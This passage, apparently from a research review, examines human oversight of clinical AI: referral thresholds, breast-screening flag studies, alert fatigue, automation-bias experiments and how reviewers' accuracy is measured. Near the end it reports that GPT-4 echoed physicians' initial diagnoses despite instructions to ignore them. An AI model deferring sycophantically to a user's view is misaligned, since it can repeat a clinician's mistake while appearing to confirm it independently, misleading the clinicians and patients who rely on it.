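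### Letting a model choose the reader

An uncertainty threshold also doesn't account for the reviewer's accuracy. A case that is hard for the model may be even harder for the doctor. Learned referral, or "learning to defer", addresses this by training a model to decide who should read each case. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the ideal rule, which is to refer a case if the human is at least as likely as the model to be right.

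Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right about one X-ray and the radiologist has a 50% chance. Learned referral leaves the case with the model, while an uncertainty threshold would probably flag it. On another X-ray, the model has a 92% chance of being right and the radiologist has a 98% chance. Learned referral sends that one to the radiologist, although the model's confidence seems high. To estimate these chances, developers need past cases with the true answer, the model's answer and a clinician's answer.

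Most studies have simulated the clinician, but *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used radiologists' actual readings of 324 chest X-rays for 14 possible findings. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time and the radiologists 91.9%. A standard referral model, which chose between the AI's answer and the radiologist's, did no better than the AI. A version that could also send the radiologist the AI's advice was right 97.5% of the time and referred 38% of cases to a person. When radiologists received the advice every time, they were right only 92.3% of the time.

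The best version used only the finding in question as input, and adding the image didn't help. It had apparently learned which reader is better suited to each finding, which a hospital could list on one page. Sun and colleagues also had to pool up to ten radiologists into one average reader, so the result may not hold for any particular radiologist.

A real reader's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which specificity on mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their system tracks each reviewer's recent accuracy and refers fewer cases to the reviewer when that accuracy falls. They tested it on simulated reviewers, and in breast screening the data needed to measure a reviewer's accuracy could take years to become available.

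Referral can change the reviewer's accuracy too. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained three referral methods on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. When the methods referred 10% of the images, they referred between 38% and 48% of those with a pneumothorax, about four to five times the overall rate. The model still handled more than half of the pneumothorax cases.

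Pesenti and colleagues tested how an uneven mix of cases affects people's judgments by having 226 members of the public sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. People given an even mix correctly classified 72% of the smooth galaxies. When 90% of the pictures were smooth, accuracy on them fell to 62%, perhaps because people began to doubt a long run of identical answers. Radiologists may behave differently, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a catch rate measured on ordinary cases will hold for flagged ones.

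### Flagged errors still have to be caught

A flag corrects nothing by itself. For any of these rules,

share of AI errors corrected = share of AI errors flagged × catch rate on flagged cases

If the flagged cases include 60 of every 100 errors and the reviewer catches half of those, the review corrects 30 errors. The reviewer sees another 30 but misses them, and even a perfect reviewer would not correct the remaining 40, because they were never flagged.

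The hospital could correct 48 errors by raising the catch rate to 80%, or 45 by flagging 90% of the errors. But flagging more errors usually means flagging many more cases, and the reviewer may then check each one less carefully. If the catch rate fell to 30%, flagging 90% of the errors would correct only 27, fewer than the hospital corrects now.

The London arbitration study shows that human review can discard most of the interval cancers flagged for it. Warren and colleagues report that the first human reader or the AI flagged 44 of the 136 women with interval cancer (32.4%). After arbitration, only 12 were still flagged (8.8% of the 136, or about 27% of the 44). With two human readers, the figures were 15.4% before arbitration and 5.9% after, so arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage in spotting these cancers early.

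### Why most flags are false

When a disease is rare, even a good system flags mostly healthy people. Take an invented AI with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, and run it on 10,000 patients:

| Share with the disease | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 800 | 69% |
| 5% | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 0.6% | 54 | 994 | 5% |

The AI is equally good in every row. The last row has so many healthy people that a 10% error rate among them produces far more false flags than the 54 true ones. Sossavi and colleagues estimated that at a prevalence of 0.6% only about 3% of their readers' recalls would turn out to be cancer.

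Flags that follow a human reading are even less likely to be correct, because the readers have already found most of the disease. In Aberdeen, routine reading found 106 cancers before the software's flags were considered. Of the 1,345 flags that followed, 11 (0.8%) led to a cancer diagnosis. The flags were still useful, because without them those 11 women would have received a clear result. The share of true flags is therefore a poor guide to where to set the threshold, and the number of extra reviews for each extra cancer found is more useful.

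### The price of the eleventh cancer

GEMINI, the Aberdeen study, allows that calculation. The software ran live at a sensitive setting, and de Vries and colleagues simulated a stricter one on the same 10,889 women.

| Setting | Flags | Women recalled | Extra cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (live) | 1,345 | 55 | 11 |
| Stricter (simulated) | 896 | 45 | 10 |
| Difference | 449 | 10 | 1 |

On average, the sensitive setting took 122 reviews for each cancer found and the stricter one took 90. Finding the eleventh cancer took 449 further reviews, far more than either average, and led to nine recalls of women without cancer.

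One cancer is little evidence for a policy, but Hungarian data show a similar number of extra reviews per additional cancer found. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, used software from the same company in the same role. In live use, 1,186 flags led to the detection of 11 extra cancers, and a stricter simulated setting would have found 10 of them with 457 flags. When the earlier multicenter pilot is included, the looser settings found three more cancers than the strict one but required 1,479 more reviews, or 493 per additional cancer.

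The Aberdeen reviews were quick. A team member timed them with a stopwatch:

| Time for the review | Flags | Women recalled | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

De Vries and colleagues report that about 90% of the reviews took no longer than an ordinary mammogram reading, which averages 59 seconds. They take this as a sign that these senior readers were "willing and able to critically assess and quickly override the AI opinion". The readers' reasons fit this view. In 54% of the dismissed cases, they saw no notable change from earlier mammograms, which an experienced reader can check quickly. The software didn't compare mammograms over time, and adding this comparison might remove many of these flags.

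Careless dismissals would also be quick, though. We can't tell whether these were sound or careless without knowing how many of the 1,290 dismissed women later developed cancer, and the three-year follow-up isn't available yet. The higher recall rate in the slow reviews also doesn't show that reviewing more slowly would find more cancers, because readers naturally spend longer on mammograms that worry them.

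At 30 to 60 seconds each, 449 reviews take one reader about four to seven and a half hours, and each review involved two or three readers. Many programs would probably accept that much reading time to find a cancer early, but they might hesitate more over the nine needless recalls.

The type of cancer the flags find also matters, and choosing a threshold only by counting cancers ignores it. In the German study by Lehnen and colleagues, all nine invasive cancers that only the software found were of a type that tends to grow slowly. Four of the 13 cancers that the software missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type.

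### Work that moves to someone else

Flags can also shift work to scarcer staff. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, calculated what would have happened if an AI had replaced the second reader for 115,973 mammograms from five NHS screening services. Human readings before arbitration would have fallen by 46%, from 249,916 to 133,943, but arbitration readings would have risen by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408.

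Total reading time still falls by 32% if an arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. An arbitration would have to take about 25 times as long as an ordinary reading to cancel the saving. But some services let radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitrations, so a service short of senior readers could save thousands of hours overall and still have a longer queue for arbitration.

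How much arbitration increases depends on a center's existing arbitration rules. Warren and colleagues found that arbitrations rose by 142% at a London center that arbitrated only disagreements, but by 22% at another center that already arbitrated every recall.

Kelly and colleagues then ran the AI at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect anyone's care. They had chosen the threshold using data mostly from 2016, and it was far too sensitive for 2023. At one of the two services that ran the sites, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. At the other, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%. Newer mammography machines were probably part of the reason, and the human readers had also become less likely to recall women.

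After about two weeks, the team reset the threshold to keep the AI's recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's and the predicted arbitration rate below 2.5 times the usual rate. The first service then met the recall target, at 6.7% against 4.7%, but the second did not, at 10.0% against 4.7%. If the system had been live from the first day, the arbitrators would have had to review the extra cases while the team adjusted the threshold.

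### When clinicians stop reading the alerts

Electronic prescribing shows that clinicians can end up overriding most flags when flags become routine. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a recent review, cites a study in which clinicians overrode a median of 87% of drug interaction alerts, with a range of 49% to 96% across health systems. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that clinicians can get into the habit of overriding alerts and dismiss important ones too.

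A high override rate doesn't prove that this has happened, because overriding a false alert is correct. The review describes a hospital where clinicians got an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A clinician who dismissed every alert there would have been right 92% of the time but missed about four important alerts per admission. The hospital withdrew the system and cut the number of alerts by 75%.

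Clinicians who override an alert sometimes plan to follow up later. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) covers an alert about treating high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243 (59.6%), and in 650 of those cases they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. If they did, the alert worked reasonably well in those cases, even though a simple count of overrides would treat them as failures.

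Some evidence suggests that getting many alerts is itself harmful. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a study in which British nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who got fewer than 10. Busy shifts may differ in other ways, though, and the study relied partly on the nurses' own accounts. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), overrides became more likely with each further alert about a painkiller, but many of these patients had already taken the drug without trouble, which is a sensible reason to ignore a repeat. By contrast, nurses rarely saw the San Diego sepsis alert and nearly always answered it.

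### Setting the threshold

A hospital can set a threshold for flagging cases by working out how many flags its reviewers can handle and how many are worth reviewing, given the harm of a missed case.

1. Run the system silently on recent local patients. For each possible threshold, count the flags per week and, where outcomes are known, the errors among them. Data from old machines won't do, as the London sites found.
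2. Convert the reviewers' time into a maximum number of flags. Suppose a service screens 1,000 women a week and its senior readers can spare three hours between them. If each flag takes two readers a minute, they can review 90 a week, or 9% of the women. The estimate should allow for slow cases, since about one in ten Aberdeen reviews took more than a minute.
3. Work out the price of each step to a lower threshold. In Aberdeen the last step cost 449 reviews and nine needless recalls for one cancer. If the program considers a needless recall as bad as 50 reviews, the total is 449 + 9 × 50, or about 900 reviews. The step is worth taking if finding a cancer early is worth more than that. Patients should have a say in these weights, because they bear the recalls and the missed cancers.
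4. Compare the two limits. If the harm justifies more flags than the reviewers can handle, the hospital needs more reviewers or better flags, and its managers should know that the current threshold reflects staffing. The Hungarian service tightened its threshold before going live for this reason, cutting the share of flagged mammograms from 11.2% to 7.4%. If the reviewers could handle more flags than the harm justifies, the hospital should leave the spare time unused.
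5. Check whether one threshold suits every kind of case. Lehnen and colleagues found no cancers among the top-scoring mammograms that the software had flagged only for less suspicious calcium deposits. Dropping those and adding masses with the second-highest score would have raised the number of cancers the software flagged from 102 to 107 out of 115, but also its flags from 1,223 to 1,759. They worked this out after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new patients.
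6. Agree in advance on the flag rate that will trigger a reset, and check it within the first two weeks and after any change of equipment. Weekly figures jump around when a disease is rare, so one odd week is weak evidence of a fault.
7. Reserve a few reviews each week for random unflagged cases. In the example with 90 reviews a week, setting aside 10 would give the service 300 such cases in 30 weeks.

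## Setting the order, time and information for the review

Before a case reaches a reviewer, a hospital has to decide whether reviewers give their own judgment before or after they see the AI's output, and whether they know it came from an AI. The hospital also decides what else they see, how long they have and whether they can overrule the system without asking anyone. Researchers have tested most of these choices, often by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. Having reviewers judge first, the most obvious safeguard, has done worse in these tests than its supporters hoped.

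### How much harm wrong advice does

In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what was presented as a new AI product. Sánchez explains that the AI was fake. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to win the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

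| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The study compared these results with readings where the suggestion was right, not with unaided readings, so part of the gap reflects the help that right suggestions gave. The study's AI was also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which makes it much worse than the systems in clinical use.

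A missing mark can mislead readers too. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI marks. For the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many errors.

Under Article 14, overseers should remain aware of automation bias, and many hospitals will try to achieve this through training. A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, suggests that training isn't enough. The 44 physicians, recruited in Pakistan, had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output. They worked through six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according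 to NEJM Clinician.

The researchers gave half of the physicians recommendations that contained errors in three of the six cases. The trial's registry record, Veeva's *automation bias in physician llm diagnostic reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but detectable by a trained doctor. Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This is an average over all six cases, so if the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial shows that training didn't prevent the harm, but not whether training reduced it.

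### Wrong advice from an AI, or from anyone

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object in a reply that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, whatever its source. A physician who heard the same errors from a colleague might have done just as badly. The objection is fair, because no group in the trial received the errors from a person.

An older experiment, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), supports them. It gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong for two. Human experts prepared all the advice, but some physicians saw it labeled as AI output and others as an experienced radiologist's opinion. Radiologists did about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and physicians from internal and emergency medicine about 38% better. The label made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when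 it carried the AI label, but their skepticism didn't protect them from the errors. Individual radiologists also differed widely. About 28% rejected the wrong advice both times, and another 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times.

Doctors sometimes agree with a wrong AI by coincidence, because a hard case can mislead both in the same way. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* by running the AI in the background even when physicians couldn't see it. Thirteen Spanish family physicians carried out 260 simulated consultations. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, their leading diagnosis matched it 56% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 39% if they couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. About 70% of the matches with a visible suggestion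 would probably have happened anyway, so counting every match as automation bias would have greatly overstated the problem.

To separate the effects, a trial could randomly assign physicians to work on the same cases with no advice, with wrong advice labeled as AI output, or with the same wrong advice labeled as a colleague's. Both kinds of advice would need to include some right answers so that physicians couldn't succeed by rejecting everything. The drop in accuracy from no advice to a colleague's advice would measure the effect of wrong information. Any further drop under the AI label would be automation bias in the strict sense. The 2021 experiment had both labels but no group without advice.

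Whether clinicians defer to AI in particular or to any plausible advice affects the choice of safeguard. If they tend to follow any plausible advice, warnings about AI will do little, and the timing of the advice may matter more. Physicians usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, as Gaube, Suresh and colleagues point out, whereas software can give its answer before they have started.

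### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Hospitals can use a technique called cognitive forcing, which requires reviewers to examine the evidence and commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This seems to have helped in Agudo and colleagues' *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, in which laypeople judged whether defendants were guilty. When the AI was wrong, they were less accurate if they saw its assessment before judging.

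Schlicker and colleagues tested the technique in an experiment published in November 2026. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced physicians. They classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, after reading that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Half of them saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording (the AI-first group). The others classified each recording alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own (the judge-first group).

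The recordings came in blocks of ten, each with five normal and five abnormal sounds. Nobody told the participants that the AI's answers became less reliable with each block.

| Recordings | AI accuracy | False alarms | Missed abnormal sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 11–20 | 60% | 3 | 1 |
| 21–30 | 50% | 3 | 2 |
| 31–40 | 0% | 5 | 5 |

In the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

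Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they would have scored higher by accepting every AI answer. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy was the same as the catch rate. Accuracy in that block was 65% in the AI-first group and 52% in the judge-first group, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

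Schlicker and colleagues had expected the opposite. The gap is uncertain because each group had only 24 people. The published averages and spreads give a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 27 points. The experiment gives no sign that judging first helps, but it doesn't establish that it does harm.

The most troubling result is that the judge-first group's initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so these participants often gave up the right answer for the AI's wrong one. Their confidence in their initial answers also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

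Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18.

The experiment has limits. More than a third of the participants had not yet qualified, and all of them heard recordings without examining a patient or seeing vital signs. The AI got worse in the same order for everyone, so tiredness could have contributed to the results, although participants' initial answers stayed steady, which makes this less likely. The last block combined a complete failure of the AI with mismatched pictures, so it is unclear which mattered more. Real faults are usually less extreme, which might make them harder to notice, and clinicians on a ward also have other patients waiting.

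### Why another trial looks more encouraging

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) also varied the order. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Some saw its diagnoses before giving their own, while others answered first using ordinary reference works, then revised their answers after seeing the AI's. In both groups, the system could also list the physician's diagnoses beside its own, with the evidence for and against each.

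The AI-first group scored 85% on average and the judge-first group 82%, up from 75% on its initial answers. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

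The AI helped in one experiment but not in the other, and neither experiment showed an overall advantage in judging first. The customized GPT-4 scored 87% on its own, so physicians who moved toward its answers usually improved. The heart-sound AI was right on only 20 of its 40 recordings. The physicians with GPT-4 also spent more than ten minutes on a typical case and had a written critique to check, while the heart-sound participants got a one-word answer and could only replay the recording.

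The GPT-4 trial provides much less evidence about catching errors, because the researchers didn't plant any. Among physicians who judged the case before seeing the AI's output, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw it. With an AI that was wrong more often, scores could easily have fallen more often than they rose.

Other studies confirm that wrong advice can make people less accurate even after they have made their own judgment. Küper and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 dermatologists classify 24 images before and after seeing AI advice. Their accuracy rose by 3 points when the advice was right and fell by 7 when it was wrong. At those rates, the advice helps overall only if the AI is wrong less than 30% of the time. In *The impact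 of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants gained 13.4 points from right advice and lost 4.8 from wrong advice, with students losing 9.6 from wrong advice.

Judging first also leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the AI's answer. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) used such records to report that individual physicians corrected between 35% and 47% of their own wrong diagnoses after seeing AI advice. Without a record, a hospital can't tell whether a reviewer who agrees with the AI reached the same view independently or just accepted the output. Judging first may also help clinicians keep their skills.

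A hospital that wants two independent opinions must also hide the reviewer's answer from the AI. In a sample of 58 cases from the GPT-4 trial, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had. The physician's answer sometimes influenced the model despite instructions to ignore it. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, report that this influence can make the AI's recommendations better or worse. The AI might therefore repeat a physician's mistake while appearing to confirm it independently.

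*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* proposes recording the reviewer's judgment and the model's separately, before either has access to the other's. The paper presents this as an idea to test, but it is easy to implement. The software sends the model only the patient's data and holds its answer until the reviewer has finished.

### Telling reviewers that the source is an AI

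Reviewers may treat an opinion differently if they know where it came from. In the mammogram study by Sossavi and colleagues, four second readers learned whether the first reader was an AI or a radiologist in a random half of their cases. When they knew it was an AI, they corrected an error in 19.1% of the readings, compared with 13.6% when they didn't know. (These percentages appear to include readings with no error to correct, which is why they are so far below the overall catch rate of 48%.)

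Greater suspicion could have led readers to dismiss correct marks too. Of the 13 correct AI marks that the readers dismissed, seven came when they knew the source and six when they didn't. Disclosure therefore didn't clearly increase these dismissals, although the numbers are too small to rule out an increase. The readers dismissed none of the cancers that a human first reader had marked. Prejudice against AI can't fully explain this difference, since the readers hadn't been told that six of the 13 marks came from an AI. The AI's many false alarms or badly placed boxes may have drawn attention away from the real cancers.

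This result seems to conflict with the chest X-ray experiment, where the AI label made no difference to accuracy, probably because the mammogram readers knew more about their AI. They had practiced on ten cases and read a one-page summary of its performance and common mistakes, so they knew from the label to expect a lot of false alarms. In the X-ray experiment, advice with either label was equally likely to be wrong. A hospital should tell reviewers both that an output comes from an AI and how that AI usually fails.

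### Choosing what else the reviewer sees

A display that included color-coded confidence raised scores in one trial, while explanations have mostly failed to help reviewers catch errors. Another option is to change the form of the advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with complex sepsis. The physicians saw one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. They also made one decision without advice. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible choice.

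| Advice shown | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The AI's advice on these cases was poor, yet the physicians who saw a single recommendation did best. They did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, but their lead over unaided physicians could be due to chance. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a similar treatment, such as a slightly different amount of fluid, and these adjusted plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans that differed more from the recommendation. They also showed some automation bias, because they chose the exact treatment the AI recommended more often than unaided physicians did, whether it was good or bad.

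This experiment does not support the FDA's 2022 warning that a single answer may encourage automation bias more than a list. The physicians said that several conflicting options were confusing, and a few said that a single recommendation made them think harder about the case. The results also suggest that reviewers should be able to modify advice, because a physician who can only accept or reject a recommendation has no good choice when they think it is nearly right.

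Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that seeing what happened to earlier patients did surprisingly little to help physicians recognize a faulty AI. In their first experiment, 105 physicians decided whether to give a drug to each of 60 fictional patients. An AI had labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless because the drug raised every patient's chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. The physicians saw the outcome immediately after each decision.

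The physicians treated 89% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. With those choices, a physician would see about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients recover, compared with 48% of the rest. The labels would look accurate, even though the difference came entirely from the physician's own decisions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for patients labeled highly sensitive and 51 for the others, when the correct rating for both was 50.

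In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug was useless and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47.

The disease was invented, and the physicians had no information about the patients beyond the label, so trusting the AI was not unreasonable at first. No group in the experiments saw human labels or worked without labels, so the experiments can't show that the problem is specific to AI. But the same thing could easily happen in a hospital. If nurses watch patients with high sepsis scores more closely, they will find more early sepsis among them, and the score will look more accurate than it is. Reviewers would need to compare outcomes for similarly treated patients, and someone else will usually have to prepare that comparison.

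### Giving reviewers enough time

Researchers can measure how far advice moves a numerical judgment with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (AI estimate − initial estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumor cells, sees an AI estimate of 60%, and settles on 50%, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means the pathologist fully accepted its estimate.

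In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI estimates. The experts had limited time for half of the images. In a statistical model of their final answers, the AI's estimate had almost as much influence as the expert's own earlier one, and its influence grew when time was short.

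The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but about 7% of the time a wrong AI estimate led them to abandon a correct estimate of their own. Time pressure didn't make this happen more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied less on the AI. Hurried reviewers may still do well on average if the AI is good, but their review adds less because their answers stay closer to the AI's.

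Time pressure can also undermine a rule that reviewers must form their own judgment first. *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* describes judges who were supposed to read each case file, reach their own conclusion and then compare it with the AI's. They had so little time that they often followed the AI without reading the file separately. The paper argues that hospitals are at similar risk, because managers expect AI to save time and leave staff too little time to check its output.

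The GPT-4 trial shows roughly how much extra time it takes to judge a case before seeing the AI's output. The judge-first group spent 57 seconds longer on each case than the AI-first group, though this difference could be due to chance. After Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who had not always followed the procedure, the difference was 92 seconds, or about 15%. This would add about half an hour a day for a reviewer with 20 such cases. If the hospital doesn't allow for this time, reviewers will probably enter a token first answer to reach the AI's output sooner.

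### Letting reviewers act on their doubts

None of these experiments tested how much authority a reviewer needs. The participants' answers were final, and nobody had to persuade a senior colleague or depart from a hospital protocol. Even so, participants in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, though they trusted them less than the correct ones. That share could well be higher on a ward, where overruling the system can mean a difficult phone call.

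The law may add to the pressure because, as Sánchez points out, a clinician could be liable for following a wrong recommendation and also for rejecting a right one. He cites a proposal that clinicians record their reasons for accepting AI advice as well as for rejecting it, which goes a little further than the American medical boards' policy. That seems sensible, since clinicians who have to explain only their overrides can finish fastest by agreeing. For routine cases, choosing a reason from a short list would be enough.

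### Choices for a hospital

The evidence favors telling reviewers that an output comes from an AI, showing them examples of its typical mistakes, giving them one clear recommendation that they can modify, and allowing them enough time to look at the patient's data. If the review is meant to produce two independent opinions, the model should never receive the reviewer's answer before giving its own. Most of these changes are inexpensive, but each is supported by only one or two experiments.

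The heart-sound experiment also strengthens the case for hospital-wide monitoring, since so few participants noticed that the AI was deteriorating.

It is still unclear whether reviewers should judge a case before seeing the AI's output. This order seems worth using for mammograms and other cases where the reviewer would examine the evidence anyway, mainly because it produces a useful record. It suits sepsis alerts less well, because the alert often prompts the nurse to look at the patient. A hospital could ask the nurse to assess the patient before opening the score and the list of reasons, but the nurse would already know that the score was high.

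Researchers also need to test whether judging first works better when reviewers have the full patient record, or when they must give a reason before changing their initial answer. Requiring a reason is meant to stop reviewers from giving up correct answers, as participants did in the heart-sound experiment. But it could also make reviewers keep wrong answers when the AI is right, so a trial would have to measure both effects.

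## How well flagged cases have been reviewed

The share of flags that clinicians accept is a poor measure of how well they review them. Suppose two reviewers each get 100 flags, 10 of them correct, and each accepts 20. One might accept all 10 correct flags and the other only two of them. Telling these reviewers apart requires finding out what happened to the patients whose flags they dismissed, which few studies have done.

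### Why breast screening has the best evidence

Breast screening programs record what each reader decided, whether arbitration upheld it and what any biopsy found. They also invite the same women back every two or three years. If a reader wrongly dismisses a flag, the cancer will often appear later, through symptoms or at the next screening round, and researchers can then check who cleared the earlier mammogram. A dismissed sepsis alert is harder to judge, because the patient may get antibiotics for another reason and never develop clear signs of sepsis.

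*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) used later cancers to compare AI-supported screening with ordinary double reading in a randomized trial of almost 106,000 women. *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (HealthDay, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93. Even a very large trial therefore yields few missed cancers to study.

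A cancer found after a clear screening doesn't prove that the reader made a mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even in hindsight, the radiologists saw signs of cancer in only 37 (31%). In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the three-dimensional mammograms that preceded 46 interval cancers. They judged that the original readers had clearly missed eight of the cancers, 19 had shown only minimal signs, and 19 had shown none.

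Kelly and colleagues also found that local screening services' databases can lack some interval cancers, so they added known cases until each service's interval cancer rate matched its rate in the national system. A study that relied only on local records could make reviewers look better than they were.

### Following the German alerts

The largest live study of flags in screening is PRAIM, in which Eisemann and colleagues followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For 260,739 of them, at least one of the two radiologists used AI-supported viewing software. The software showed an alert only after a radiologist had judged a mammogram unsuspicious.

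| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| The AI's score was above the alert threshold | 3,959 |
| A radiologist read the mammogram as unsuspicious and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The program recalled the woman | 541 |
| Further tests found cancer | 204 |

The developers had set the threshold so that about 1.5% of examinations would exceed it. No alert appeared in 1,726 of the 3,959 examinations, presumably because the radiologist had already marked the mammogram as suspicious.

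Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw. Accepting an alert sent the mammogram to a consensus conference, where both readers and a head radiologist discussed it. About half of the women with accepted alerts were then recalled, and 38% of those recalled had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all the women recalled in the AI group.

The program found one cancer for every 11 alerts that German radiologists saw, whereas the Aberdeen service needed 122 reviews per cancer at its sensitive setting. The Aberdeen software flagged a much larger share of mammograms, and only ones that two people had already cleared, so the difference doesn't mean that the German radiologists were better reviewers.

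Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This claim may be slightly too strong, because each mammogram had two readers and the published counts don't show how often the other reader had already marked the same woman as suspicious.

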